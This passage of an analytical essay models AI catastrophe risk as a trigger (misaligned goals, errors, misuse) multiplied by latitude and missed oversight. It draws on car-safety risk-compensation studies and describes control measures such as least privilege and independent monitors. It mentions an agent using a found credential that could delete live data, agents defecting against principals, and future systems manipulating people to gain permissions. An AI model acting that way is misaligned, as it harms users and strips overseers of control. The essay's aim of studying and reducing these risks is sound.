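The formula counts every catastrophe equally, whether or not civilisation could recover, so somebody concerned with extinction would need to estimate its probability separately. The formula also covers only one year, so it does not show how an honest error in safety research could raise *m* for the next generation of systems. Gradual disempowerment does not fit the formula at all, since it may happen without any single consequential action.

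Nobody has measured *m*, *e* or *u*, so a government can't use the formula to calculate its actual risk. The formula is more useful for finding which assumptions a safety claim depends on.

### Risk compensation

The jump to 1.5% depends on people taking more risk when they feel safer, which economists and psychologists call risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety devices, including seat belts, that US law had required in new cars since the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman found that drivers had offset nearly all of this benefit by driving less carefully.

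Economists have argued ever since about the size of the effect. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview with Chris Strong, Peltzman called his paper "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask a student to redo. He stood by the basic idea and said his critics accept it too, but dispute how large the effect is in particular cases.

Later evidence mostly points to a smaller risk-compensation effect for seat belts. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the direct benefit of the safety devices far outweighed it. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found no significant support for risk compensation. It also found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by much less than the US road safety agency had estimated.

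Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended that work to cover 1983 to 2019. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles. To look for riskier driving, they examined deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles, whom a driver's belt does not protect. Their main results showed no increase in these deaths, but when they gave more weight to populous states, three of four estimates showed an increase after states strengthened an existing law.

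The evidence on airbags and antilock brakes is closer to Peltzman's original claim. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and found that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. But only 32 of the accidents in their sample involved even a possible injury, so they could easily have missed a real benefit.

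Winston and colleagues also explain why theory alone cannot settle the matter. An airbag makes fast driving less dangerous, so a driver can keep the same speed and be safer, drive a little faster and still be safer, or speed up until she is no safer than before, or even less safe. Competition may push people towards more risk. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined Formula One racing from 1963 to 1973 and estimated that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, which left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

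The compensation in the worked example is much larger than this. Good goals reduce risk by 0.10 percentage points, and the deployers' response adds 1.47, almost 15 times the reduction. Peltzman originally found an offset about equal to the safety gain. The research on cars therefore makes some compensation plausible but does not support an increase as large as the one in the example.

AI might be different from driving. A company can run ten times as many agents, whereas a driver has little use for a car that goes ten times as fast. The company also bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe, while a driver risks her own life. If the company checked agents mainly because it feared misaligned goals, it may see little point in continuing once that fear has gone.

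There is little direct evidence that users allow an AI system more latitude because they trust its goals more. Experienced users of Claude Code allow it more latitude than new users do, and Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's stretches of work nearly doubled in length in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The Decoder reports Anthropic's view that users still allow its models less autonomy than the models could handle, so latitude could still increase. But users may also have been responding to a better product or giving it harder tasks, so none of this shows that greater trust in its goals would have led them to allow ten times as much latitude.

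### When good goals still reduce the risk

In the example, removing misaligned goals cuts the chance per action from 13 to 3 in a million. The total risk therefore falls as long as *L* × *s* grows by a factor of less than 13/3 (about 4.3). If latitude and the share missed both doubled, the risk would be 0.12%, slightly below where it began.

| Change to the worked example | Risk at the start | Risk after deployers respond |
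|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13% | 1.5% |
| Latitude grows only fourfold and oversight still misses 10% | 0.13% | 0.12% |
| Latitude grows tenfold but oversight misses only 4% | 0.13% | 0.12% |
| Better agents reduce mistakes and misuse together to 0.2 in a million | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| *m* starts at 200 in a million instead of 10 | 2.03% | 1.5% |

The last row may be the most important for someone who is very worried about misaligned goals. If such goals cause nearly all of the danger, removing them would offset the risk from much more latitude. But a tenfold rise in latitude would more than double the original risk, even if oversight stayed as good as before.

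Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make a more extreme argument about the side effects of safety measures. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further. Likewise, if a disastrous AI failure is certain and safety measures only postpone it until AI is more powerful, those measures make the disaster worse. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can improve fast enough to avoid this, because they always depend on fallible people and devices.

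Their conclusion follows from their premises, but certain failure is a strong assumption. A measure that cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.01% may postpone it for thousands of years, and people could use that time to improve their defences. The argument also applies much less to measures that limit the damage when something fails. Cappelen and colleagues call this reply "mitigation" and think it faces serious difficulties too. Still, it gives even people who expect good goals to fail eventually a reason to value the ability to recover and limits on an AI's latitude.

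### What survives of the old model

The motive-times-opportunity model is still sound for misaligned goals, the only route to catastrophe it describes. It may also be a fair approximation of the risk of existential catastrophe, if Carlsmith is right that mistakes rarely become that severe and misuse adds little.

The other routes need a broader word than "motive". Stix and colleagues already allow for a catalyst that is not misalignment, and a person's harmful intentions can be a catalyst too. With "trigger" covering all of these, the revised formula keeps the old form:

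*R* ≈ (*m* + *e* + *u*) × (*L* × *s*)

The first bracket is the trigger and the second is the opportunity. The risk is zero if either bracket is zero, but good goals eliminate only one part of the trigger, so deployers still have a safety reason to limit the system's latitude. The two brackets can also affect each other, so anyone who changes one should re-estimate the other.

### Accidents and defection

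Delegation Risk, a website about the dangers of handing work to others, proposes a related division. It multiplies the probability of each possible harm by the damage it would do and adds the results. According to its *About This Site* page, Ozzie Gooen was the main author, with substantial help from Claude, and the formulas and numbers are illustrative.

Delegation Risk's *Risk Decomposition* then sorts harms into accidents, in which a system fails at what it was supposed to do, and defection, in which it effectively works towards something other than its principal's interests. Gooen applies this to an imaginary research assistant with three parts:

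| Part of the assistant | Expected loss from accidents | Expected loss from defection |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises documents | $130 | $20 |
| Puts code into use | $1,030 | $70 |
| Coordinates the other parts | $116 | $404 |
| Total | $1,276 | $494 |

In an example with invented numbers, removing all defection would cut the expected loss by 28%. Most of that reduction comes from preventing defection by the coordinator, which hands out tasks and permissions. The example illustrates why it may be sensible to restrict one part of a system more tightly than the rest.

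Like the division between mistakes and misalignment, this one is useful because greater capability should reduce accidents but may make defection more effective. Gooen adds that limiting what a system can do makes defection less dangerous but can cause accidents, as when an agent that sees only part of a project breaks something elsewhere.

Gooen's two categories do not clearly cover delegated misuse. An agent that helps its principal plan a coup is doing what it was supposed to do and serving its principal's interests, so it has neither had an accident nor defected. The revised formula therefore needs *u* as well as *m* and *e*. Adding up expected losses also puts a thousand small accidents on the same scale as one enormous one, which suits an ordinary business budget better than an estimate of catastrophic risk.

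### Which measures lower which terms

No single measure lowers every term, and many can raise another one.

| Measure | What it mainly lowers | What it may raise |
|---|---|---|
| Training against misaligned goals and recklessness | *m* | *u*, if it mostly teaches obedience |
| More accurate agents and better testing | *e* | *m*, if a more capable agent has bad goals |
| Training to refuse harmful orders, and monitoring accounts over time | *u* | *e*, if the agent wrongly refuses urgent work |
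| Least privilege | *L* | *s*, if people get too many requests for permission |
| Reversible actions | *L* | *s*, if people rely on undoing errors and check less |
| Checks by varied models | *s* | *e*, if a weaker model also takes over some of the work |
| Tested recovery | *s* | *L*, if deployers feel safe enough to allow more |

Measures that lower *L* work whatever the trigger is. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, offers a method for choosing them. They think researchers do not yet understand AI systems' capabilities and tendencies well enough to base rules on them, so they focus on three things that people outside the system can control: the deployment context (what the system is for and where it operates), the system's affordances and its permissions.

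For example, a town that wants an agent to reduce its waterworks' electricity bill would first look at the deployment context. Drinking water is critical infrastructure, so this is a high-stakes use, even though saving electricity sounds harmless. The town would also work out what else could fail if the pumps stopped, such as the hospital's water supply.

Next it would examine the affordances. Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether each one is necessary and considering every action it would make possible. The agent needs to control the pumps but may not need any connection to the chlorine supply. At PocketOS, considering every possible action might have revealed that the credential the agent found could delete live data.

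Finally, the town would set the agent's permissions. It could let the agent change pump speeds within a safe range and require an engineer's approval for anything outside it. Stix and colleagues also advise preparing for future systems that might manipulate people into granting them more permissions, but that is mainly a precaution against misaligned goals.

However, nobody can realistically list every action an affordance allows. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) points out that actions that seem safe separately can combine harmfully. A thousand small changes in pump speed might each stay within the allowed range but together wear out the pipes.

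Rules may also have to cover more than the company that uses the agent. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it. Weak safety rules that apply only to the specialist can reduce safety, while suitable rules for both can improve safety and performance. The result comes from a simplified game, but a regulator that limited only the waterworks' software supplier should at least check how the developer of the underlying AI system would respond.

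### What the limits cost

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. This creates extra work when the task turns out to need another permission. If an agent does 200 jobs a day, 5% of them need an extra permission, and each request takes 15 minutes of somebody's time, the company's staff spend two and a half hours a day on requests. An agent that never had to ask would be more useful, but *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* notes that the features that make agents more capable and efficient, such as broader access and less oversight, conflict with safety.

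Making actions reversible often costs less. A company that pays $5 million in bills a day could hold each payment for 24 hours so that staff can cancel it. At 5% annual interest, the delay would cost its suppliers about $685 for each day's bills. Keeping deleted files for a month would mostly add storage costs. But urgent work, such as balancing a power grid, can lose its value if it is delayed, and some actions can't be made reversible.

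Using a different developer's model to check consequential actions means paying for a second system and waiting for its answer. It will also block some harmless actions, and if it wrongly blocks 1% of 10,000 actions a year, someone has to sort out 100 false alarms. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* reports that its automatic check may slightly affect cost and speed and occasionally blocks harmless actions. That check does not use a rival's model, so a more independent one might cost more. Anthropic also recommended continuing to run the agent in isolated environments, because the check could still let some risky actions through.

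Tested recovery means practising restoring lost data and working without the agents. Switching the agents off for two days a year would lose about 0.5% of their working time, and the company would also need to keep staff who know the work. The value of this preparation may not be obvious until a backup fails, as TV4's apparently did.

Practice cannot help if the damage is permanent. For such cases, *The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends being prepared to give up deployments with unacceptable risk, even though this means losing everything the agent would have contributed.
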